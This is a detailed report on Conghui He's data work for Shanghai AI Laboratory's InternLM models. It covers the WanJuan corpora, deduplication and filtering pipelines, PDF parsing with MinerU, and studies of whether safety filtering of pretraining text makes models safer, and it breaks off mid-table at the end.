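# Conghui He's data work behind the InternLM models

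## Conghui He, OpenDataLab and the InternLM models

Conghui He is a computer scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. His team runs OpenDataLab, a public platform for AI datasets, and builds WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a family of corpora for training large models. The laboratory trained InternLM, its series of language models, partly on these corpora.

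Pretraining is the first, longest and most expensive stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The text is split into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and the corpus can contain trillions of them. Much of the text typically comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages released in periodic dumps. Developers then shape the model's behaviour with a far smaller set of alignment data, made up of instructions with answers and human preferences between answers. Most of what He's team has published about language-model data concerns the pretraining corpus.

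### From supercomputing to a data platform

Conghui He trained in supercomputing. His CV from 2024 describes a doctorate at Tsinghua University, where he simulated earthquakes using the ten million processor cores of Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest computer. The simulation won the 2017 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications. He then spent a year at Tencent working on software for analysing WeChat's social graph, and in 2019 joined the Chinese AI company SenseTime, where he led more than 70 engineers. He has held an appointment at Shanghai AI Laboratory since 2021, at first jointly with SenseTime. The appointment is probably no longer joint, because a mirrored copy of his home page, *About Me*, describes the SenseTime job in the past tense, and OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* gives only his laboratory title, "Young Scientist and Project Investigator".

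Datasets for AI are scattered across websites in incompatible formats, so anyone who wants to train on two of them together must first write code to convert one into the other's format. *OpenDataLab* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform of the same name that hosts the datasets, records each one's source and licence, and provides a common language for describing their contents. The paper's example merges two well-known collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC2007 and COCO 2017, whose original formats differ. Once both are described in the common language, a few lines of code can join them.

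In 2024 the platform held over 6,500 datasets, totaling about 80 terabytes, with some 6 billion images and a trillion tokens of text. The team had put just over 100 of the datasets into the common language. The collection draws on academic publications, other public platforms and uploads by individual users, so a dataset's presence on OpenDataLab does not mean that He's team made it. OpenDataLab has since raised the count to more than 7,700 datasets and 210 terabytes. Its usage figures are less reliable: Conghui He's 2024 CV alone lists 40 million data retrievals in one place and nearly 20 million in another, both for about 40,000 developers.

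The platform also has a labelling tool, LabelLLM, that can be used to prepare alignment data. Annotators use it to collect questions and answers, grade whole conversations and rank several answers to the same question by preference. Conghui He and his colleagues recommend it for preparing the data that developers need after pretraining. They don't name any models it was used for when they describe the tool, so a link to InternLM's own alignment data is possible but undocumented.

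### WanJuan 1.0

The team released its first large corpus, WanJuan 1.0, in August 2023. In *WanJuan*, He, Jin and colleagues (2023) explain that they did so because the developers of leading models often keep their training data confidential and open data is scarce, which together hold back everyone else. The corpus exceeds two terabytes and has three parts. The text part matters most for a language model and contains about 624 million documents from eight sources.

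| Source of text | Documents | Share of documents | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 383 million | 61.4% | 434.7 |
| Chinese web pages | 220 million | 35.3% | 505.1 |
| Chinese law | 8 million | 1.3% | 35.3 |
| Chinese news | 7 million | 1.1% | 20.0 |
| Chinese exams | 4 million | 0.6% | 4.3 |
| Chinese patents | 1 million | 0.2% | 17.2 |
| Chinese textbooks | 454,000 | 0.07% | 2.2 |
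| Chinese encyclopedia articles | 92,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| All text | 624 million | 100% | 1,019.7 |

The shares are based on document counts, which make the corpus look more English than it is. English text is about 43 per cent of the total by size, but size overstates the Chinese share because a Chinese character normally takes three bytes of storage and an English letter takes one. He and colleagues do not provide a token count, which would settle the balance between the two languages.

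Web pages make up nearly 97 per cent of the documents. The English pages come from Common Crawl. The Chinese pages probably do too, since the team describes extracting text from archive files before sorting it by language, but they don't state this directly. Everything outside the two web categories is Chinese. The exam category is small but relevant, because the developers of the InternLM models advertised them by their exam scores. The sample that He and colleagues print from it is a true-or-false question on whether all living things consist of cells.

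The second part of WanJuan 1.0 consists of more than 22 million documents that combine text and images. The download holds about 200 gigabytes of text and links to the images, which users must fetch themselves. By size, 53.4 per cent of the material comes from articles on Chinese self-publishing platforms, 37.7 per cent from English Wikipedia, 5.3 per cent from established Chinese news media and the rest from a Chinese encyclopedia. The last part of the corpus is over 1,000 videos, about 917 gigabytes in total, of programme footage from two state broadcasters, China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group.

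He and colleagues filtered the text with hand-written rules, removed near-duplicates and ran classifiers for unsafe and low-quality content. They write that WanJuan "significantly improved" the knowledge, reasoning and generalization of the model trained on it. The paper reports no experiment to support this. Testing the claim would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on WanJuan.

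The WanJuan paper's abstract says in one sentence that the laboratory used WanJuan to train InternLM, which did well against models of similar size. It doesn't specify which InternLM model this was, how much of WanJuan was used, or what share of the training mixture it made up.

### The first InternLM report

The original 2023 report, *InternLM*, lists no individual authors. It credits the "InternLM Team" and five institutions, with Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime listed first. Like the WanJuan paper, it complains that OpenAI, Google and others disclose less and less about their models. The team trained its own model, which had 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on 1.6 trillion tokens.

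The team divides the corpus into six categories. Web text supplied 75.1 per cent of the tokens, code 7.6 per cent, encyclopedias 4.9 per cent, books 4.5 per cent and academic papers 3.3 per cent; the remaining 4.6 per cent is labelled "others". This account was fairly open for 2023, but coarse. The team names no dataset or web archive in the data section and gives no language figures, saying only that languages other than English and Chinese made up a small percentage. A single paragraph on cleaning lists four stages: sorting by language, filtering by rules, filtering with a small language model trained on high-quality text, and deduplication.

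The team also split pretraining into phases, each with a target for what the model should learn, and changed the data mixture from one phase to the next. If a phase fell short of its target, the engineers could resume from its end point instead of starting again. They took care not to sample the same data twice when they changed the mixture. The report gives the overall mixture but not the mixture for each phase, so readers can't tell which data the model was trained on last.

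At about four bytes per token, the terabyte of text in the public WanJuan corpus comes to roughly 250 billion tokens, so it could have supplied at most about a sixth of InternLM's training data if the laboratory used each document once. WanJuan's text has no section for code or academic papers, which together made up 175 billion tokens of InternLM's training data. Its encyclopedia text, at a tenth of a gigabyte, would yield a few tens of millions of tokens, compared with 78 billion in InternLM's encyclopedia portion. The overlap must therefore lie mostly in web pages, and most of InternLM's first corpus remains unpublished.

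The same report briefly describes the alignment data. The InternLM Team collected about 5 million prompts and responses, including single questions and longer conversations, and widened the range with self-instruct, a technique in which a language model writes new instructions and answers from a few examples. For the preference data, the team took users' prompts from online conversations and added toxic prompts of its own. People and language models wrote answers to these, and annotators recorded which they preferred. The team used these preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and then used reinforcement learning to train InternLM to give higher-scoring answers. The team found that this last step can reduce toxic output. The report omits the source of the 5 million pairs and the identity of the annotators.

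### The models since 2023

As The Decoder reported at the time, the laboratory at first published only documentation for the 104-billion-parameter model and kept the model itself back. Smaller models with open weights followed, and the documentation became vaguer about data. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, InternLM's model card mentions "trillions of high-quality tokens" and little else. For the 20-billion-parameter model, InternLM's documentation promises cleaner pretraining data than the 7-billion one had, with added material rich in knowledge. The main releases are these:

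- **2023:** InternLM, with 104 billion parameters in the report and 7 and 20 billion in the open versions. The 20-billion model dates from 20 September.
- **2024:** InternLM2, which InternLM released in sizes of 7 and 20 billion parameters on 17 January. Cai and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, described it on 26 March.
- **2025:** InternLM3, and Intern-S1, the first of a line of models for scientific work.
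- **2026:** Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview; in July, a 397-billion-parameter base model for scientific agents, the subject of NetEase's *397B参数追平万亿模型，上海AI Lab发布科学智能体新基座* (2026); by September, Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview.

Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*, covers the two September models for the newspaper China Science Daily. Intern-S2 is for long research tasks and performs at the level of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on benchmarks of mathematical proof. Atria Dawn Preview is an agent model for research and engineering, which the laboratory built on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Zhipu chose the pretraining data for GLM-5.2, so what He's team has published about its own corpora doesn't describe that part of Atria Dawn Preview's training. The evidence on WanJuan is most informative about the models of 2023 and early 2024.

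### He's part in the work

The clearest statement that He led the data work for InternLM is his own, in his 2024 CV. He writes that he led a team of over 30 researchers and engineers that curated the model's training data, and that he was responsible for collection, cleaning, standardization and balancing. His later home page makes the broader claim that he "oversees the data pipeline" for InternLM and for InternVL, the laboratory's models for images and text. It puts the pipeline's output at 70 trillion tokens from 100 petabytes of raw data. That is more than forty times the number of tokens used to train the first InternLM. OpenDataLab also lists InternLM among his key projects, but that page belongs to his own team, so it adds little independent support.

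Authorship is better evidence, though it is uneven. He is the first author of the WanJuan paper and of the OpenDataLab paper. Jiantao Qiu is the first author of the paper on WanJuan-CC, a corpus of English web text that the team released in February 2024. He lists himself as a corresponding author of that paper in his 2024 CV, meaning that he answers for the work and may well have supervised it. The InternLM2 report by Cai and colleagues lists 100 authors in largely alphabetical order and assigns no roles, so He's name there shows only that he participated. His name on a paper is not a strong sign of close involvement in general, because he has so many papers. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Conghui He*, lists a January 2026 preprint as his 163rd.

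Conghui He probably ran the group that prepared much of InternLM's pretraining text. The papers do not show which filters he designed or which thresholds he approved, and they do not link him to any particular decision about InternLM's alignment data.

In public, He talks mostly about data quality and infrastructure. His talks include tutorials on OpenDataLab at two computer-vision conferences in 2023 and a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 on MinerU, the team's tool for turning PDFs and other documents into training text. He also has three short opinion essays on his home page. In one, he argues that "raw compute has diminishing returns" and that better data now brings larger gains. He contrasts Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used 200,000 processors for what he counts as a 10 per cent gain, with DeepSeek-R1, which got comparable results at a fraction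 of the cost. The example is weaker than it looks, because he credits DeepSeek's result to reinforcement learning as well as data distillation, and neither has much to do with cleaning a pretraining corpus.

Another essay says the team made MinerU open source "not out of idealism, but out of strategy". Conghui He compares data infrastructure to a road, which gains value as more people use it. This argument is more pragmatic than the one in the WanJuan paper, which presented openness as a remedy for other companies' secrecy. It also suits tools better than corpora, since a company that gives away a parser can still keep the parsed data to itself.

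None of the three essays deals with safety. Conghui He addresses it most directly in the WanJuan paper, where he and his coauthors list among their contributions that they "ensure data safety, high quality, and value alignment". By value alignment they mean filtering out pornography, violence and bias before pretraining begins. This is narrower than the usual sense, which is training a finished model to behave well.

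## Turning web pages and PDFs into training text

The first InternLM report covered data cleaning in one paragraph. Two papers from early 2024 cover it in much more detail. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WanJuan-CC*, built a corpus of English web text from 90 Common Crawl dumps, and Cai and colleagues prepared the pretraining text for InternLM2. The two pipelines are similar enough that one web page can illustrate both.

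### From a web page to readable text

Common Crawl stores each page as a browser would receive it, with menus, scripts and layout code around the text. The WanJuan-CC and InternLM2 teams both ran Trafilatura, an open-source program that extracts the main text, and then pycld2, a library that guesses the language. WanJuan-CC kept only pages marked as English, while InternLM2 also needed Chinese pages.

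Hand-written rules then deal with text that came out broken. Jin and colleagues started from rules other developers had published for two earlier corpora, Gopher's and C4, and added their own. Some rules repair a page by normalising odd characters or cutting bad lines. Others reject the whole page if it has too few letters, too many line breaks, hardly any punctuation or impossibly long words. Neither paper gives the cut-offs, so an outsider could only approximate this step.

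The page then goes through deduplication and the safety filters. The two papers call the remaining text "safe data", and a last step removes advertising and bad writing from it. Annotators marked sample pages as advertising or not, and Cai and colleagues counted a page as advertising even if only part of it was. For fluency, annotators judged consistency, noise, information content and grammar, which together gave an overall verdict. Typical failures were pages of article summaries or product descriptions strung together.

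The researchers used these labels to train two classifiers based on BERT, a language model small enough to run over billions of pages. They classed pages that passed both as high-quality data. Neither paper gives the number of labelled pages or the classifiers' error rates, so it's hard to say how much good text the classifiers discard.

### Finding near-duplicates

The web contains many reprinted articles, and Common Crawl often collects the same page again in a later dump. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. Both groups cut each document into overlapping five-word sequences to calculate one. The similarity J of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences found in either.

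One changed word can break five sequences, so J falls quickly. Two 1,000-word pages that differ in about 35 scattered words have a J of roughly 0.7. Cai and colleagues chose 0.7 as the threshold for InternLM2. Jin and colleagues mention "a certain threshold" but don't give its value.

Comparing every pair is infeasible, since 42 billion documents form nearly 10²¹ pairs. The standard shortcut, MinHash, replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function turns every five-word sequence in a document into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability J, because every sequence in their combined pool is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents match only if they share that sequence. Both groups used 128 hash functions, so each signature has 128 numbers. The share of positions where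 two signatures agree estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.04 when J is 0.7.

A second trick, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing all the signatures. It divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and treats two documents as a match if they agree on every number in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability J^r, and they fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance of a match is therefore:

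1 − (1 − J^r)^b

Neither paper gives b or r. As an illustration, 16 bands of 8 numbers would use all 128 hashes and put the steep part of the curve near 0.7:

| Similarity J | Chance of a match (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

With these settings, the chance of a match rises gradually with similarity. Some pairs above the 0.7 threshold would be missed and some below it would match, unless a further step checked the candidates. Neither paper describes such a step.

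The pipeline processes the latest Common Crawl dumps first, so when documents match, it keeps the newest. This tilts the corpus towards recent years. Jin and colleagues found that later dumps supplied more of their high-quality text, which they attributed partly to this rule and partly to Common Crawl's growth.

### How much survives

Jin and colleagues report the percentage of documents lost at every step. The document counts below are calculated from those percentages and their starting figure of about 68 billion English documents.

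| Step | Removed at this step | Documents left | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and language detection | 47.4% | 68 billion | 52.6% |
| Hand-written rules | 37.8% | 42 billion | 32.7% |
| Deduplication | 90.2% | 4.1 billion | 3.2% |
| Safety filters | 14.3% | 3.6 billion | 2.7% |
| Advertising and fluency classifiers | about 50% | 1.9 billion | 1.48% |

Deduplication removes far more documents from this corpus than any content filter does. It removes about 38 billion, while the safety filters remove about 600 million. RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon language models, lost only about half its data to deduplication. Jin and colleagues say they chose to be stricter because duplicates can harm a model. They didn't try a looser setting, so the paper has no evidence on whether the extra strictness helped.

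The safe data came to 2.22 trillion tokens (9.71 terabytes) and the high-quality data to 1.0 trillion (4.45 terabytes). The team probably set the cut-off to reach a target size, since the high-quality total is a round number and the paper describes scoring all the safe data and then selecting a trillion tokens. It released 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the high-quality data.

### Does the cleaning make a better model?

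To compare WanJuan-CC with RefinedWeb, Jin and colleagues trained models of identical design on each. They first trained a pair with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and measured perplexity on four collections of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the language-modelling loss, so lower is better. The WanJuan-CC model had lower perplexity on all four, but by less than 2 per cent on books, Wikipedia and general web text. The difference was larger on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, where it scored 5.78 against 6.15. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that WanJuan-CC's text is more fluent.

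The second pair had 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | RefinedWeb | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 58.65 | 62.22 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a short story) | 70.44 | 71.83 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 41.86 | 44.46 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 60.71 | 58.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.92 | 74.21 |
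| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 55.33 | 57.54 |

WanJuan-CC does better on four of the six benchmarks and worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The average gain is about one point, and the paper gives no margin of error. It loses 2.6 points on HellaSwag, as much as it gains on SuperGLUE. Filtering for fluency might favour tidy prose over the messier pages that describe everyday activities, though this is speculation.

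The experiment compares two whole pipelines, so it can't isolate the effect of the advertising classifier, the safety filters or the strict deduplication. That would require training a separate model without each of them. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the larger test, because it used twice as many tokens as the team released.

### Is this the text InternLM2 learned from?

The methods in the two papers match down to small details. Both use the same extraction and language tools, 128 hashes, a preference for newer dumps and a blocklist of exactly 36,289 words. Of the WanJuan-CC paper's 26 authors, 19, including Conghui He, are also authors of the InternLM2 report, and another five appear in its acknowledgements.

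The sizes are just as close. Cai and colleagues list 3.6 billion English web documents, totalling 9.1 terabytes, and WanJuan-CC's safe data holds about 3.6 billion documents and 9.7 terabytes. InternLM2's English web text and WanJuan-CC therefore very likely share a source. This is an inference, because Cai and colleagues cite neither WanJuan 1.0 nor WanJuan-CC, and Jin and colleagues don't mention InternLM2.

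Cai and colleagues describe a pipeline that ends with the advertising and fluency classifiers, but their total of 9.1 terabytes is twice the size of WanJuan-CC's high-quality data and close to the size of its safe data, which has not been through those classifiers. They may have counted the documents before the last filter, or set that filter more loosely. Counting early seems more plausible. At WanJuan-CC's ratio of 4.4 bytes per token, 9.1 terabytes is about 2.1 trillion tokens, and InternLM2 was trained on only 2.0 to 2.6 trillion in all, including Chinese, books, technical literature and code.

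### Code and long documents

Code needed a different quality test. Cai and colleagues found that coding style was a poor guide to quality, and they note that even experts find it hard to identify code that would be useful for training a model. They trained a scoring model on roughly 50,000 labelled samples, had annotators check its most confident predictions, revised the guidelines and repeated this for three rounds. Its scores matched human judgments in some programming languages but not others, and more training data barely helped, so they used it only for the languages where the two matched. It rated 16.8 per cent of the code as high quality, which the language model was trained on several times, and 69.9 per cent as moderate, which was usually used once. The team dropped the remaining 13.3 per cent.

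To filter long documents, Cai and colleagues followed a method from *LongWanjuan* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Conghui He co-wrote and which is the only WanJuan paper in InternLM2's reference list. The method takes texts over 32 kilobytes and tests whether the earlier part of a text helps a language model predict the later part. Lv and colleagues slide a 4,096-token window along the document and have the model predict the last quarter of each window twice, once from the preceding three quarters and once from only the quarter just before it. In a coherent text, the longer context should lower the loss. If it raises the loss, the text is probably several unrelated pieces stuck together, and Cai and colleagues remove it.

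Lv and colleagues also counted connectives, pronouns and distinct words, and used all these measures to sort long texts into coherent works, collections of fragments and garbage. When they checked 200 texts by hand, the sorting was right for 91 per cent of the English texts and 80 per cent of the Chinese texts, but only 58 per cent of the Chinese collections of fragments. The Chinese text in their own corpus comes from WanJuan 1.0. Cai and colleagues adopted the method but don't say whether they used the corpus.

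### PDFs and MinerU

The laboratory promoted InternLM3, its 2025 general model, as trained on fewer but better tokens. He's team worked on two ways to get better tokens, improving the sources and improving the selection.

Scientific papers and textbooks are good sources, but they mostly exist as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page but not the reading order. Simple extraction tools are fast and accurate on plain text but fail on formulas and tables. MinerU, the team's parser, first checks whether a document is a scan, then uses separate models to find the blocks of text, formulas and tables. It drops headers and page numbers, puts the text in reading order and rewrites formulas in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.

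OpenDataLab writes in its *MinerU* documentation that the tool "was born during the pre-training process of InternLM" and originally focused on symbols in scientific literature. This fits InternLM2's corpus, which contains about 149 million technical documents and 1.2 million books. Cai and colleagues don't name the parser they used for these, so the evidence connecting MinerU to InternLM is OpenDataLab's own account.

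*MinerU2.5* (2025) compares the older MinerU with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o by edit distance, the amount of correction the extracted text would need, with 0 as perfect. On academic papers, the older MinerU scored 0.023, close to Gemini's 0.018 and far better than GPT-4o's 0.120. On slides and magazines, it scored about 0.4, much worse than either model. OpenDataLab's *MinerU2.5 Pro 2605 1.2B* (2026), a May update to the tool, reduces errors in recognising the parts of a page.

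### Learning which text to keep

The 2024 pipeline tested for advertising and fluency separately. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), with Conghui He as corresponding author, studied how to combine many such scores into one. They used 25 scores, including WanJuan-CC's advertising and fluency scores and four new ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. To produce the new ratings, they had Meta's Llama 3.3 grade 500,000 documents and trained small classifiers to imitate its grades.

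The method gives each score a weight and ranks documents by the weighted sum. To find good weights, the researchers:

1. draw a random set of weights, select the top-ranked documents and train a small model on them;
2. measure that model's language-modelling loss on a separate set of text;
3. repeat this with many other sets of weights, then fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights;
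4. search a much larger number of weightings with the regression, and average the few with the lowest predicted loss.

They tested the result by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public corpus. With randomly selected data, the models averaged 43.8 per cent on eight benchmarks. Meta-rater raised that average by 3.2 points, while doubling the amount of randomly selected data raised it by 1.9. The best single score, a rating of educational value developed by another group, added 2.4 points, so combining 25 scores added a further 0.8. The advantage persisted in models of up to 7.2 billion parameters. Those are still far smaller than the laboratory's recent models, and the Intern-S1 report doesn't mention Meta-rater in its account of pretraining data.

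### Searching for science

The Intern-S1 Team (2025) needed much more scientific text. Intern-S1's continued pretraining used 5 trillion tokens of text, over half of them scientific.

Its PDF pipeline first parses every page with MinerU. A detector then looks for equations, special symbols and other signs of possible parsing errors, and sends the doubtful pages to a large vision-language model, which is 20 times slower than MinerU. Only 5 per cent of pages from archived libraries and 3 per cent from web PDFs went to the large model. On those figures, parsing a library takes about twice as long as using MinerU alone, and a tenth as long as using the large model for every page. The team then removed about 20 per cent of the library tokens as garbled or duplicated, and a filter for educational value cut the web PDFs by half.

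For web pages, the team moved from judging each page to judging whole sites. A language model evaluates a few hundred pages from a site, and the team uses the results to keep, discard or rewrite all the site's pages. This catches faults that recur across a site, such as an unusual navigation bar, without running the model on every page, which would take too much computation.

The team searched separately for text in six sciences. A strong language model labelled a sample of pages for each field, and the team used the labels to train classifiers that need less compute, then searched the remaining pages with them. Human checks found that the share of text from the target fields rose from about 2 per cent to over 50 per cent, so up to half of what the search returned was still off-topic. The team doesn't report how much of the scientific text on the web the search missed.

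The Intern-S1-Pro Team (2026), in *Intern-S1-Pro*, went further and had models write much of the new material. The laboratory built this trillion-parameter model by expanding Intern-S1, then trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Captions in scientific papers seldom describe what a figure shows, so the team cut figures out of PDFs with MinerU2.5, removed duplicates and had other models write detailed descriptions. A half-billion-parameter model filtered out garbled, repetitive or empty descriptions. This produced about 270 billion tokens of captions, 4.5 per cent of the 6 trillion. The team also turned database tables into prose and had a model add reasoning to bare scientific answers. Errors in such data can come from the model that wrote the text as well as from the source.

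### Starting from Qwen

The laboratory no longer trains these models from scratch. Intern-S1 starts from Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Intern-S1-Pro inherits that base. Intern-S2-Preview starts from the later Qwen3.5. The laboratory's filters therefore cover only the text used in continued pretraining. Alibaba chose the text from which these models first learned language and general knowledge, so WanJuan-CC's filtering figures do not apply to it.

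The starting model may also have had some alignment training already. In a comparison using a small model, the Intern-S1 Team found that versions already trained to follow instructions did slightly better than base models, mainly at coding, and concluded that they are an acceptable starting point.

The newer reports also describe ordinary cleaning in less detail. For basic text processing, the Intern-S1 Team refers readers to the technical reports of Qwen and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and describes only the three parts of its own pipeline that it considers distinctive. The Intern-S1 report's section on text data doesn't include a deduplication threshold or the size of each blocklist, both of which were in the InternLM2 report.

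## Removing unsafe text and screening the alignment data

WanJuan 1.0 already had safety filters in 2023. Conghui He and colleagues trained separate Chinese and English classifiers to find pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and other toxic material. They used FastText, a library whose text classifiers run fast enough for hundreds of millions of documents. They don't explain where the training labels came from, how much text the classifiers removed or how often they were wrong.

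Conghui He and colleagues say they removed bias, among other things, for the sake of value alignment, but they describe no classifier for it. It might fall under "other toxic themes", or the team may have caught some of it in the manual checks that the paper mentions in passing.

### The four filters

By early 2024 the laboratory had a more elaborate system. The WanJuan-CC paper (Jin et al.) and the InternLM2 paper (Cai et al.) describe the same four filters: a list of blocked domains, a list of blocked words, a toxicity classifier and a pornography classifier.

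The domain list covers about 13 million websites and the word list has 36,289 entries. Neither group explains how it compiled the lists. Filtering by words can remove harmless pages, since a medical page and a pornographic one can share much of their vocabulary. Both groups therefore tried to leave out words that would remove too much text, and relied on the two classifiers to find unsafe text that the word list missed.

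The toxicity classifier is a BERT model trained on comments from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. The contest used six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Jin and colleagues counted a comment with any of these labels as toxic.

The comments are short, in English and mostly from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so they represent the web imperfectly. A standard BERT model can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and neither group explains how it scored longer pages. InternLM2's corpus includes 929 million Chinese web pages, but Cai and colleagues name no Chinese training data for the toxicity classifier, so it isn't clear how they filtered those pages. The labels mostly concern tone, so the classifier is unlikely to flag a politely written guide to fraud that contains no insults or threats.

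For the pornography classifier, Jin and colleagues took 100,000 pages from known pornographic sites and the same number from elsewhere. A site's reputation doesn't reliably show whether a particular page is pornographic, so they relabelled the pages with an API and ended up with 60,000 examples. People labelled some of these by hand to make a test set. Jin and colleagues don't name the API, but it was probably Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity and related qualities. Cai and colleagues used Perspective to label their own pornography data.

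Jin and colleagues promise to report how well the two classifiers perform, but the paper contains no such figures. It also says only that the four filters together removed 14.3 per cent of the documents that reached them, so readers can't tell which filter removed the most.

### Masking personal data

Jin and colleagues kept pages that contained personal data but masked the data. They wrote search patterns for eight types: IP addresses, passport numbers, GPS locations, email addresses, phone numbers, identity card numbers, bank account numbers and physical addresses. They replaced each match with a generic placeholder. Patterns work well for email addresses, which all have the same form, but less well for physical addresses, which vary. The list doesn't include people's names. The paper has no count of the items the patterns found or missed.

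Cai and colleagues do not mention masking in their account of InternLM2's data. If InternLM2's English pages came from the same source as WanJuan-CC, the team may have masked them too, but this is undocumented.

Developers still use these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing near-duplicates to reduce memorisation, filtering out explicit content and scrubbing sensitive personal data.

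### Is the filtered text cleaner?

To test the result, Jin and colleagues drew 100,000 random documents each from WanJuan-CC, RefinedWeb and RedPajama, another public corpus. Perspective scored every document from 0 to 1 on seven scales. For each threshold t, the researchers calculated p(t), the percentage of documents with a score above t. They then reported the area under that curve, where lower is better:

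| Scale | RefinedWeb | RedPajama | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.48 | 4.02 | 3.45 |
| Profanity | 2.88 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Sexually explicit | 2.42 | 2.19 | 1.28 |
| Insult | 2.39 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| Threat | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Identity attack | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

WanJuan-CC does best on every scale. The area is simply the average score times 100, though. A document with score c is above every threshold from 0 to c, so it adds a length of c to the total. For N documents:

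area = 100 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

WanJuan-CC's 3.45 for toxicity means an average score of 0.0345, which reveals little about the worst documents. Suppose every page in one corpus scores 0.0345, while in another 3.45 per cent of pages score 1 and the rest 0. Both would get 3.45, but only the second has pages that a safety filter should remove. The full curves would show the difference, but Jin and colleagues print only the areas under them.

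The test isn't independent of the filters either. If Perspective labelled the pornography classifier's training data, then text that passes the classifier should score low on Perspective's sexually explicit scale. WanJuan-CC's score on that scale is 42 per cent below RedPajama's and 47 per cent below RefinedWeb's, compared with 14 and 23 per cent for toxicity. The toxicity scores are also linked to the filters, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, ran the Kaggle contest.

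Some of the improvement may come from the advertising and fluency classifiers. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that selecting text for educational content also tends to lower toxicity. Scoring the same corpus immediately before and after the safety filters would isolate the filters' effect.

### Harmless text that filters remove

Word lists and toxicity classifiers also flag harmless text, and they flag some groups more than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four published filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. The filters included a list of sexual terms used for the C4 corpus and a classifier trained on the same Kaggle comments as the laboratory's own classifier.

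The researchers compared groups among the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The word list flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those about cisgender people. It was a bigger problem than the Kaggle-trained classifier for sentences mentioning Central Americans, flagging 99.3 per cent of them while the classifier flagged 8.1 per cent.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure how often filters wrongly flag sentences in ordinary web text.

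Dialect also causes errors in harm detection. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors misclassified slurs that queer speakers had reclaimed, and performed worst on text by the communities they were meant to protect.

None of this measures the laboratory's own filters. The laboratory chose its blocked words cautiously, which should reduce the problem, but neither Jin and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues report checking which groups or topics their filters removed most.

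### Does filtering make a model safer?

Cai and colleagues write that toxic and pornographic text makes a model more likely to produce unsafe content, but neither they nor Jin and colleagues test this claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow, which may be part of the reason. But Jin and colleagues had already trained models on WanJuan-CC and RefinedWeb to compare the models' accuracy, and measuring the toxicity of their output would have taken little extra work.

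Other researchers have since tested filtering directly, and the results depend on what the filter removes. Filtering has worked best on specific dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their pipeline looks similar to the laboratory's, with a word list followed by a relative of BERT, but their classifier could clear a page that the word list had flagged, whereas any of the four filters in WanJuan-CC could reject one.

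The strictest filter used the word list alone and removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they scored at the level of chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt.

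Toxic text is a different matter. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and had Perspective score its output from 0 to 100. These are the results on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups:

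| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
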